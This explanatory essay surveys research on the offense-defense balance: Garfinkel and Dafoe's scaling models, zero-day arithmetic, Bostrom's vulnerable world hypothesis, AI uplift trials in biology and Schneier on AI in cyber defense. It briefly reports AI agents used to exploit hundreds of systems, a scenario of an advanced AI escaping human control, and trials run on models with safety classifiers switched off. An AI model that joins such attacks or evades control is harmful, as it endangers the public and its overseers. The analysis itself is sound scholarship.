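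Van Evera argues that larger armies helped attackers in the 1790s and defenders by 1914, which roughly fits the pattern. But neither case isolates the effect of growth on both sides, because France raised its mass army before its opponents did, and machine guns and barbed wire came into use between the two periods.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main illustration is the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Allies ran a long deception campaign to hide where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops over many plausible sites. This gave the Allies superior numbers on the beaches they chose. Landing from the sea is so difficult that, by Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, the Allies still suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders. They also seem to have been close to the limit of how many troops they could usefully concentrate. Even with five beaches and several waves of troops,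 they had problems with congestion, particularly on Sword Beach.

It is conjecture, but the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably if both sides had had much larger forces, and the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims on the mainland if both had had much smaller ones. The landings also succeeded partly because the Allies brought in reinforcements by sea faster than the Germans could by land. The simple model leaves out reinforcements, but Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic mechanism remains when they add them or use a more realistic law of losses.

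### Searching for unknown vulnerabilities

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about but the people who could repair it do not. Stuxnet exploited four of them in Windows. In their model, the attacker is anyone looking for zero-days in a system, and the defender is, collectively, everyone with an interest in repairing it.

Earlier work on this question was limited. Publishing a program's source code makes vulnerabilities easier for both attackers and defenders to find, and researchers had debated, but not settled, which side benefits more. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to find the same vulnerabilities as defenders. If so, defenders' searching barely reduces the vulnerabilities attackers have, and more searching by both sides strongly favors attackers.

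The model starts with N vulnerabilities in the defender's systems and makes three assumptions. What one side finds is unrelated to what the other finds. No new vulnerabilities appear during the period. Each unit of effort finds one vulnerability, until none are left. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A). The chance that the defender has missed any one of these is (N − min(N, D))/N. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero-days:

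E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 10 vulnerabilities and equal effort, the results are as follows.

| Effort on each side | Found by the attacker | Chance the defender missed each one | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 percent | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 percent | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 percent | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20 percent | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest more, the attacker gains until the defender has found half of the vulnerabilities, and loses after that. Rescorla's argument fits the early stage, when the defender has found few of them. In a system with 1,000 vulnerabilities, a defender who finds 10 reduces the number of usable vulnerabilities the attacker finds by only 1 percent. Rescorla's argument conflicts with Garfinkel and Dafoe's only if defenders can search thoroughly enough to pass the halfway point. Determining whether they can requires data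 on how often separate searchers find the same vulnerability.

The halfway point also matters less to an attacker who needs only one zero-day. Suppose each side's effort determines exactly how many vulnerabilities it finds, but which ones it finds is random. The attacker then has no zero-day only if the defender has found all the vulnerabilities the attacker found. When each side finds 8 out of 10, the chance of this is 1 in 45, so the attacker has at least one zero-day about 98 percent of the time. When each finds 9, the figure is still 90 percent. For such an attacker, defensive scaling comes very late, when the defender has found nearly all the vulnerabilities.

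Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the model to automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. If investment means the ability to find vulnerabilities, giving both sides a better tool is like increasing both sides' investment, so it should help attackers first and defenders later. But people search in different ways, while highly optimized tools may tend to find the same vulnerabilities as one another, which would help the defender. Suppose a tool raises both sides' effort from 2 to 5, but the defender is now certain to know about half of the vulnerabilities the attacker finds and has a 50% chance of knowing about each of the others. The attacker then has about 1.25 zero-days, compared with 1.6 before.

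For this reason they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They are more confident about the long term. If tools let defenders find a large majority of the vulnerabilities in their systems, faster than developers introduce new ones, they should clearly benefit.

### Four conditions for the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat both models as cases of a more general one. It has an attack surface, the set of all points at which an attack could succeed. Each side's investment gives it some coverage of each point, up to a maximum. On a front, coverage is the number of troops at a point, and in software it is whether a side has found a given vulnerability. Each point has its own contest success function, and a further rule combines the results into the overall success of the attack. Four conditions together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

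- **Local defense superiority.** Where the defender has maximum coverage of a point, the attacker achieves almost nothing there.
- **Defensive saturation.** Above some level of investment, the defender has maximum coverage of every point.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level, the attacker's coverage of at least one point is so much greater than the defender's that it probably achieves something significant there.
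- **Aggregative success.** The overall attack achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and something significant if it succeeds at one.

As both sides invest more, the attacker's success must first rise and later fall. With no investment it achieves nothing, at some middle level it finds a gap in the defenses, and at a high enough level no gaps are left.

In the invasion model, equal growth in both forces never starts to help the defender if attackers lose only half a soldier for each defender, because the defender then has no local superiority. When each side has 2, 5 or 10 units, the attacker gets 1.8, 3.75 or 5 units through. At 10 units both sides have filled every point on the front, and further growth leaves the figure at 5. If attackers lose two soldiers for each defender but the front is a mountain pass with only two points, there is no gap to exploit, and equal forces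 never break through. In missile defense, saturation is the doubtful condition, because interceptors miss and can interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment there to favor only the attacker, and think saturation is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones.

The aggregative success condition doesn't hold if an attack needs several vulnerabilities at once. In the ten-vulnerability model with equal effort on both sides, an attacker who needs four, as Stuxnet's designers apparently did, would have them at most about 10 percent of the time. The attacker's chances still rise and then fall as both sides invest more, which fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for this pattern.

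A government can know that all four conditions hold in a conflict without knowing where the turning point is. To predict whether the next increase in spending will help the attacker or the defender, it also needs some idea of the size of the attack surface and how much of it each side already covers. This seriously limits the theory's use for prediction, because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities a program contains.

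### Three ways technology can move the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which technology can affect the offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computer networks did. It can change how investments turn into results in an existing form of conflict, so the same two armies would get different outcomes with the weapons of 1850 than with those of 1910. Or it can change how much each side invests, by making countries richer or by making weapons cheaper and more powerful.

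In the invasion model, a change in weapons and an increase in army size can have the same effect, so the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which one happened. With 2 units on each side, 1.2 of the attacker's units break through. If machine guns raise the attacker's losses per defender from 2 to 3, 0.8 get through. If the weapons stay the same but each army grows to 4 units, 0.8 also get through.

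Most writers have focused on new forms of conflict and new weapons rather than on quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this understandable. The debate was mainly about ground invasions, where analysts often counted soldiers, and technology does not increase the number of soldiers as directly as it increases the number of vulnerabilities a tool can find. Weapons also kept changing while armies grew, which hid the effect of army size. A few writers had come close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's view. Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay suggested that defense may be harder in conflicts between small societies, such as hunter-gatherer groups, than between countries. Jon Lindsay suggested that the costs of staying anonymous in a cyberattack, and of identifying the attacker, may scale in a way that eventually favors defenders.

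*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that changes in quantity are also easier to predict than changes in quality, a distinction it borrows from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The first dreadnoughts, a new class of battleship, were a qualitative change, and the later race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. A new kind of weapon usually calls for new tactics, which armies discover partly by trial and error, and this limits how well anyone can predict its effects. Adding more of the same weapon may have more regular effects.

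They expect artificial intelligence to make changes in quantity more common, because copying software costs little and automated weapons may be cheap to build in large numbers. It will also bring qualitative changes, and they say the greatest effect might come from one that nobody has foreseen. The two kinds of change are hard to separate in practice. A tool that finds more vulnerabilities may also find the same ones as everyone else's tool, in which case it changes both the amount of investment and how investment turns into results.

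### When both sides find the same vulnerability

Both models have a single round in which each side applies everything it has, so they leave out the order of events. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this. They expect that adding rounds would not change the basic pattern in most cases, but say they have not explored this in depth.

The order of events could reverse the result on the front. When each side has 5 units, a single wave of 1 unit destroys the 0.5 units of defenders at a point and is destroyed too. If the attacker sends its other 4 units through the same point in later waves and the defender does nothing, all 4 get through. But the defender would try to move in its 4.5 units from elsewhere. The outcome then depends on who moves faster, so the reserves and depth that Biddle emphasizes matter again.

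In software, the zero-day model counts a vulnerability as harmless if both sides find it, even if the attacker found it months earlier. An informal computer simulation drops this assumption. Attackers and defenders search a grid for vulnerabilities, and whoever finds one first benefits. On a very small grid, both sides search everything, so multiplying both budgets changes nothing. On a very large grid, the defender almost never checks the squares that the attacker checks, so larger budgets help only the attacker. The simulation's maker had checked it little and offered it as an illustration, but the logic is sound.

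The zero-day model can show the same thing. Suppose that when both sides find a vulnerability, each is equally likely to have found it first, and that the attacker can use it if it was first. With 10 vulnerabilities:

| Effort on each side | Attacker's usable vulnerabilities, if the defender neutralizes everything it finds | Attacker's usable vulnerabilities, if the first to find it wins |
|---|---|---|
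| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the race, the attacker's success rises and then levels off at half of all vulnerabilities, because even a defender who finds every vulnerability finds half of them too late. Local defense superiority fails, so there is no later phase in which more investment helps the defender.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a similar race for a single vulnerability. If the attacker finds and exploits it at a rate of 1 a month and the defender finds and repairs it at a rate of 3, the attacker wins 25 percent of the time, and doubling both rates doesn't change that. In the model, the defender commits to its spending first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. More defensive spending can therefore change how much the attacker invests, whereas Garfinkel and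 Dafoe's scaling measures hold the ratio between the two investments fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds again if the defender can search first. A company can test its software before release, when nobody outside can attack it, and any flaws it finds then are harmless. With enough testing, the company could approach the zero in the first column of results. The race better describes software already in use.

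Real attacks can be worse for defenders than either column suggests. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a maker of print-management software. The attackers used hundreds of AI agents to exploit vulnerabilities that were already public. They first ran code on a real target in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would not count these vulnerabilities because they were no longer zero-days, but finding a vulnerability protects a system only after someone has repaired the flaw.

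Cosandal and colleagues build their own model around these delays. New vulnerabilities keep appearing, and the defender takes time to discover each one, then puts it in a queue for repair. Meanwhile, attackers who know about a vulnerability attract others, and each leaves after exploiting it. The average number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare repair capacity, which is the repair rate minus the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear.

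In their example, the defender meets both requirements at first, and each vulnerability is exploited 34 times on average. They then double both the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others and the defender's rates of discovery and repair.

| | Before | After doubling both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defender's spare repair capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
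| Average exploits per vulnerability | 34 | No finite average |

The doubling has unequal effects because two of these rates are differences. Attackers attract others at a rate of 0.4 and leave at 0.25, so doubling only the 0.4 raises their net growth from 0.15 to 0.55. Spare repair capacity grows even more, for the same reason. Discovery only doubles, so it becomes the weak point.

The example cannot show that growth on both sides generally favors attack, because its numbers are illustrative and the result is sensitive to them. If the defender's discovery rate starts at 0.50 instead of 0.25, the same formula gives about 16 exploits before the doubling and about 1.4 after it, a large gain for the defender. The infinite average comes from a few vulnerabilities that stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers grows without limit. In a second version by Cosandal and colleagues,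 attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite. Their model does show that equal doubling on both sides can make a manageable situation unmanageable, and that adding time can change the basic pattern, which Garfinkel and Dafoe had expected to hold.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes a game with many rounds in which the attacker works through the steps needed to exploit a vulnerability while the defender works through those needed to repair it. AI does not help with every step equally, so a tool that doubled both sides' speed at finding vulnerabilities could still favor attackers if it did little to help with testing and installing repairs.

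### When the attack surface grows

Saturation is possible only if the attack surface stays small enough for the defender to cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a front of fixed length, which is reasonable for a border. But software's attack surface can grow, because companies keep adding code and better searching can uncover kinds of vulnerability that nobody could find before.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) compares tools that search faster with tools that search more creatively. A faster tool may find more vulnerabilities at first, but a more creative one eventually finds them at a higher rate. Faster tools are better for cleaning up a program before release, when the aim is to leave attackers few vulnerabilities to find. More creative tools could backfire by continually finding new ones.

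In the zero-day model, a more creative tool raises both effort and N, the number of vulnerabilities that anyone could find. Suppose each side can find 5 of 10 vulnerabilities, which gives the attacker 2.5 zero-days on average. A tool that doubles each side's effort to 10 leaves the attacker with none if N stays at 10. If it also raises N to 30, the attacker has about 6.7, even though defenders find twice as many vulnerabilities as before.

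A company's attack surface can also grow because it has more systems to watch. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender who must spread a limited capacity to analyze warning signs across multiple systems. It calculates how much one more unit of investment by the attacker changes the chance of a breach, relative to one more unit by the defender. A ratio above 1 means that the attacker's extra unit has more effect.

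Suppose the ratio is 0.5 with one system. With ten systems that share no information, each gets a tenth of the defender's attention, so the ratio rises to 5. If a warning on one system is fully useful for protecting the others, the ratio stays at 0.5 however many systems there are. If warnings are only a tenth as useful elsewhere, the ratio for ten systems is about 2.6.

Even with full sharing, adding systems makes a breach somewhere more likely, although the ratio stays the same. The result without sharing depends on the assumption that analyzing more systems takes proportionally more effort. Bono treats this assumption as a cautious benchmark and notes that automated analysis may come closer to handling additional systems with little extra effort.

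Bono's model also weakens the case for defensive scaling because the attacker's investment both strengthens its attacks and makes the defender's tools less effective, for example when the attacker learns to evade them. The more the defender has spent on those tools, the more the attacker gains by undermining them. A defender who starts with the advantage can therefore lose some of it as its own spending grows. On a front, the equivalent would be new weapons that worked especially well against well-fortified points.

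### When only one side invests more

When both sides' investments grow in proportion, the pattern is quite robust to the ratio between them. If the attacker always spends four times as much as the defender in the ten-vulnerability model, it has 3.6 zero-days when the defender spends 1, 7.5 when the defender spends 2.5, and 2 when the defender spends 8. The attacker does better throughout than it would with equal spending, but its success still rises and then falls.

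The pattern disappears if only one side invests more. If the defender's effort stays at 2 while the attacker's rises from 2 to 10, the expected number of zero-days rises from 1.6 to 8 without ever falling. If the attacker's effort stays at 2 while the defender's rises from 2 to 8, the number drops from 1.6 to 0.4. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice for companies only if they invest in defense, and that an attacker who invests anything will have the advantage over a company that invests nothing.

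Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants a vulnerability repaired as a single defender. This is sensible for finding vulnerabilities, since one researcher's discovery can lead to a repair for all users. But it makes it easy to overlook that each user still has to install the repair, and some may never do so. A software maker could find every vulnerability in its product while many of its customers remained exposed to all of them.

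## The view that greater intelligence on both sides favors attack

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more capable defenders to gain in the long run if they can reach saturation, meaning they cover every point of the attack surface. Other writers doubt that defenders can do this. They argue that attackers have the easier task and that smarter people and machines on both sides will increase the attackers' advantage. Their strongest example is biology, where one successful attack could spread by itself.

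### One success is enough

A defender has to hold every point, because an attacker needs to get through at only one. If each point holds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a defender with two points holds both with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. A defender with N points holds them all with probability 0.99 to the power N.

| Number of points | Chance that all hold, if each holds 99 percent of the time | Chance that all hold, if each holds 99.9 percent of the time |
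|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 percent | 37 percent |

A defender who wants a 99 percent chance of holding 1,000 points can let each one fail only about once in 100,000 attacks. Better defenses also don't always make a defender safer. If the failure rate at each point falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while the number of points grows from 100 to 1,000, the chance of holding them all stays at about 37 percent. Greater intelligence could have this effect because people use it to build new systems as well as to protect old ones, and because it makes attacking every point easier.

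One reply is that attackers can't always keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the defender catches the attacker after 10 percent of the failures. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is then only about 9 percent, however many points of attack there are. But the chance that at least one of ten such attackers succeeds is about 62 percent. The threat of capture also does little to deter people who can stay anonymous or do not care what happens to them.

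Defenders can also put several barriers behind each point, so that an attack fails if any one of them holds. If each barrier stops half of all attacks, five barriers let through about 3 percent and ten let through about 0.1 percent. An attacker who tries each of 100 points has a 96 percent chance of getting through somewhere if each has five barriers, but only a 9 percent chance if each has ten. Adding barriers reduces the risk much faster than adding points increases it. This works only if the barriers fail independently, and a clever attacker will look for a flaw that opens several at once.

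The points may not be independent either. If 100 companies use the same program and it has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of any breach is 1 percent instead of 63 percent. But a flaw would expose all 100 at once, so breaches would be rarer and much worse.

### Defensive effort spread over many systems

These calculations assume that the reliability of each point is fixed. In *The Adversarial Discount*'s model, reliability falls as the number of systems grows, because the defender's capacity to analyze warning signs is spread across more of them. The title refers to the share of a defense's effectiveness that the attacker's investment removes.

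Bono starts with the odds that a system would hold without AI-based defense, multiplies them by 1 + E, and divides the result by H, where E is the effect of the defense and H is how much AI has strengthened the attack. E rises with the defender's investment and with the warning signs it can analyze, and falls with the attacker's investment.

For example, suppose H is 1 and a system without AI-based defense holds 95 percent of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. An E of 9 raises the odds to 190 to 1, so the chance of a breach falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If the defender has to divide the same capacity among ten systems, E falls to 0.9 for each, and each system's chance of a breach rises to 2.7 percent.

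| Number of systems | Breach at a given system, no shared signals | Breach at any system, no shared signals | Breach at any system, signals fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 10 | 2.7 percent | 24 percent | 5 percent |
| 100 | 4.6 percent | 99 percent | 41 percent |

With 100 systems and no shared signals, each system is almost as exposed as it would be without the defense. If the systems fully share signals, each keeps the full E of 9. The chance of a breach somewhere is still 41 percent, because the attacker needs only one success.

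The defender does even better if it can analyze each new system's warning signs without taking capacity away from the others. E then grows in proportion to the number of systems, and the chance of a breach anywhere stays at about 0.6 percent, even with 100 systems. Both conditions are hard to meet together, but if they hold, a large attack surface does not have to favor the attacker.

Bono also argues that sharing signals can discourage complex attacks. An attack that moves through several systems leaves related traces, and a defender who can connect them is more likely to notice it. Attackers may respond by choosing simpler and less powerful methods, but a government attacking a valuable target will probably change its methods and continue. Shared signals also do little against the first stage of an attack through a supplier, since the compromise spreads to customers automatically.

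Sharing between companies would help more, because some campaigns are visible only across many victims. But each company gets only part of the benefit of what it shares, so companies are likely to share too little. Bono bases this conclusion on general economic reasoning, not the model.

### Choosing the time and place

Attackers also choose when and where to strike. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* applies this to a future in which advanced AI systems protect people from one another. An AI guarding a house could not wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy its computer with a laser. To be safe, it would have to monitor and control a much larger part of the world, possibly all of it.

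This makes greater intelligence a problem for the defender even if both sides are equally intelligent, because the more ways of attacking an opponent can invent, the more the defender has to watch. But the example assumes that the household defends itself alone. In practice, power companies protect their own lines and the police look for people with dangerous weapons, so no single defender has to watch everything. Defenders also know what they are protecting and can prepare it in advance, while an attacker who prepares on a large scale risks discovery.

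Defenders may have less freedom to act than attackers. According to *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an AI that obeys its owners would have to stay within the law, because the owners would be liable for what it did. For example, if a hostile AI were running on computers abroad, a private company's AI might have no right to break in and shut it down. Governments can authorize such actions, as they do for police and armies, but probably not as quickly as an attacker can act.

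### Inventions for which no defense exists

Some attacks succeed because nobody has a defense against them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

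Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. He imagines that anyone could have made a bomb with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics or confiscate all glass, but the secret would have come out and many cities would have been destroyed. He thinks it was luck that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

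Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

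He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use very destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| Type-2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful actions that add up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
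| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the planet into a different form of matter |

The offense-defense balance matters most for Type-1. Type-2a depends largely on the advantage of striking first, and the other two do not require an attacker.

Type-1 is the one-success argument applied to people. If a million people can use a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing to in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If only 1,000 people could use it, the chance would be 0.1 percent. The danger therefore depends on how many people can use the weapon as well as on how many want to.

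The outcome also depends on how much damage one attack can do. Bostrom compares two weapons that a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years if it were a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release.

The world stays vulnerable to a weapon until people find an affordable protection against it or lose the ability to make it. The hypothesis supports the view that greater intelligence favors attack mainly because faster research on both sides produces new weapons sooner, and some of them may have no defense.

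Faster research also produces protections sooner. The hypothesis could be true even if almost every new technology helped defenders, because one bad exception is enough. This makes it hard to dismiss, but it also means the hypothesis is little help in judging any particular technology.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The historical record is some evidence against it, because no civilization appears to have destroyed itself through its own invention, and an event that killed 15 percent of humanity would have left survivors to record it. But the record covers only technologies people have already invented, and research aided by much greater intelligence could produce very different ones.

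Michael Nielsen (2025) makes a related argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the basic danger is that it would give people great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. Even an AI that perfectly obeyed its user could help that user cause a catastrophe. He thinks many people dismiss the danger because they find it implausible that such an AI would escape human control.

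### Protecting a vulnerable world

Bostrom thinks that halting technology or changing people's motives would offer only limited protection, and that a general solution would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. For black balls that individuals could use, this could mean monitoring everyone in the world in real time, perhaps before anyone invents the technology. More targeted measures could reduce particular dangers. In biology, for example, he suggests background checks for workers in some laboratories and letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

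AI could make such policing more effective, so greater intelligence might help the world leave the semi-anarchic condition. Attack would remain easy, and protection would come from control over potential attackers. A government with that much control could abuse it, and Bostrom notes that he does not settle whether such control would be desirable overall.

Other writers have extended this reasoning to advanced AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the writer hopes that the governments that first control such systems will declare a global moratorium on developing and spreading them, enforce it with their own AI and share the benefits widely. The writer fears that otherwise someone ruthless will gain control and create a permanent dystopia. The essay adds that Steve Byrnes, another AI safety writer, reached similar conclusions through somewhat different reasoning.

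The proposal depends on government cooperation and a trustworthy enforcer. The Course Correct rejects the idea of a single offense-defense balance but concludes that new defensive technology will not be enough. It argues that people who want to prevent catastrophes rely too much on such technology and do too little to improve the institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and stop attackers.

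### When damage outruns repair

Defenders often learn from attacks by finding out how the attacker got in and fixing the weakness. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this doesn't work for a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover, so people have to prevent it the first time.

Even a smaller attack can do most of its damage before a defense is ready. Contagious disease is the clearest case, because each infected person can infect others while researchers work on a countermeasure. If the number of cases doubles every five days and a countermeasure takes 100 days, one case grows to about a million after 20 doublings. If the countermeasure takes only 50 days, there is time for 10 doublings, or about a thousand cases.

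The number of doublings is the defender's delay divided by the doubling time. If a disease spread twice as fast and the countermeasure arrived in half the time, there would still be 20 doublings. Equal improvement on both sides would therefore leave the outcome unchanged, but defenders may find it hard to match an attacker's improvement.

The genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus became public in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But no regulator authorized a vaccine that had completed large trials until December, and most people had to wait longer for a dose. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the delay, so greater intelligence can shorten the design stage to almost nothing without removing most of the wait.

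In the doubling example, suppose the 100 days consist of 40 days of design and 60 days of testing, manufacturing and delivery. An AI that makes design ten times faster cuts the total to 64 days and the number of cases from about a million to about 7,000. This helps the defender a lot, but further improvements in design can save only four more days. AI might also help researchers plan trials or run factories, but testing whether a vaccine works over several months still takes several months.

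The strongest reply is that some protections can be in place before a new pathogen appears. Cleaner indoor air, masks and drugs that work against many viruses can slow an outbreak from the start. If they raise the doubling time from 5 to 10 days, the outbreak doubles 10 times in 100 days instead of 20, the same gain as halving the delay. Real outbreaks also slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. These measures could favor the defender if they were available everywhere, but people would have to pay for them before an attack that might never happen.

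Contagious weapons can also infect the attacker. This gives a government a strong reason not to use them, but it would not stop someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

### Does AI make biological attacks easier?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology." He also thinks new technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. According to The Course Correct, which quotes him, people who work on biosecurity quite often say that attack currently has the advantage. The essay's objection that either side in a conflict may become the attacker is weaker here because, according to the essay itself, the roles are clear when a lone terrorist uses a disease.

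One concern is that AI will let many more people carry out a biological attack. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts at solving laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to a researcher's post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. However, novices did about equally well with and without AI on long written questions about virology.

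Laboratory work also requires practical skill, which these tests don't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

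The trial mainly measured whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the other group succeeded, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance.

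AI did seem to help people get further. Those with access were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a technique may teach it better than reading about it. The AI models often gave wrong information about the materials for one task, and participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. A lack of practical skill and unreliable advice from AI both seem to have held people back.

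These results do not show that AI has no effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved considerably since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

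The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the stages into one project. Completing the core tasks therefore did not show that a participant could make a weapon.

Another objection is that studies should focus on experts instead of novices. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first, since experts already have the skills beginners lack. This is plausible, but there are far fewer experts than novices, so a Type-1 vulnerability would require either a larger share of experts to want to cause harm or each attack to be much more destructive.

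The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial had a stronger result, with AI making novices five times as successful. The smaller increase in outbreak risk suggests that they saw skill as only one of several obstacles. Their estimate covers attacks and accidents, but neither it nor the trial measures how much the same models help the people who detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

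## The view that greater intelligence favors defense or changes little

Faster research produces protections as well as weapons, and some writers expect defenders to gain more from it. They are mostly thinking of software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it permanently. Other writers conclude from centuries of new technology that the balance between attack and defense hardly changes. Both groups worry less about smarter machines than Bostrom does, but they disagree with each other, because a long-run gain for defenders would change the balance a great deal.

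### The slow human parts of defense

Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, thinks attackers have long had the advantage on the internet because of how the work is divided between computers and people. Computers are fast and good at repetition, so a program can attack millions of machines. Defenders have to tell real attacks from false alarms, work out what the intruder is doing and decide how to respond, which people do well but slowly.

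If AI learns to do the work people now do in cyberattacks and responses, defenders gain more because they have more of it. Suppose an intrusion takes 10 minutes of computer time and 50 minutes of a person's time, while the response takes 10 minutes of computer time and nearly 24 hours of people's time. An AI that does the human part ten times faster cuts the intrusion from an hour to 15 minutes and the response from 24 hours to about two and a half. The defender is still slower, but by a little over two hours instead of 23.

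Schneier's claim is similarly modest. He hopes AI will bring defense up to the level of attack, and he expects many of his details to be wrong. The argument also depends on AI taking over nearly all of the human work, because faster analysis helps little if managers still need a day to approve a repair.

### Fixing flaws before release

Who uses a tool first can matter more than how good the tool is. In *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, Schneier imagines an attacker and a software developer with the same automated tool for finding flaws. The attacker uses a flaw to break into systems. The developer can run the tool before releasing the program and remove the flaw so that nobody can ever use it. Schneier says he would bet on a future in which developers routinely use such tools and software vulnerabilities no longer exist.

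He expects a dangerous period first, because attackers will also run the tools on software already in use. Many cheap connected devices have no engineers to write patches and no way to install them.

In a hypothetical example, a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and the developer's tool finds 90 percent of them before release. An attacker with the same tool finds nothing, because the 100 remaining flaws are the ones the tool misses. Two years later, a better tool can find 99 percent of the original flaws, including 90 of the remaining 100. The developer can run it first and send out an update, but a security camera that runs the program and cannot receive updates keeps all 90 flaws. Testing before release therefore fully protects a program only until tools improve.

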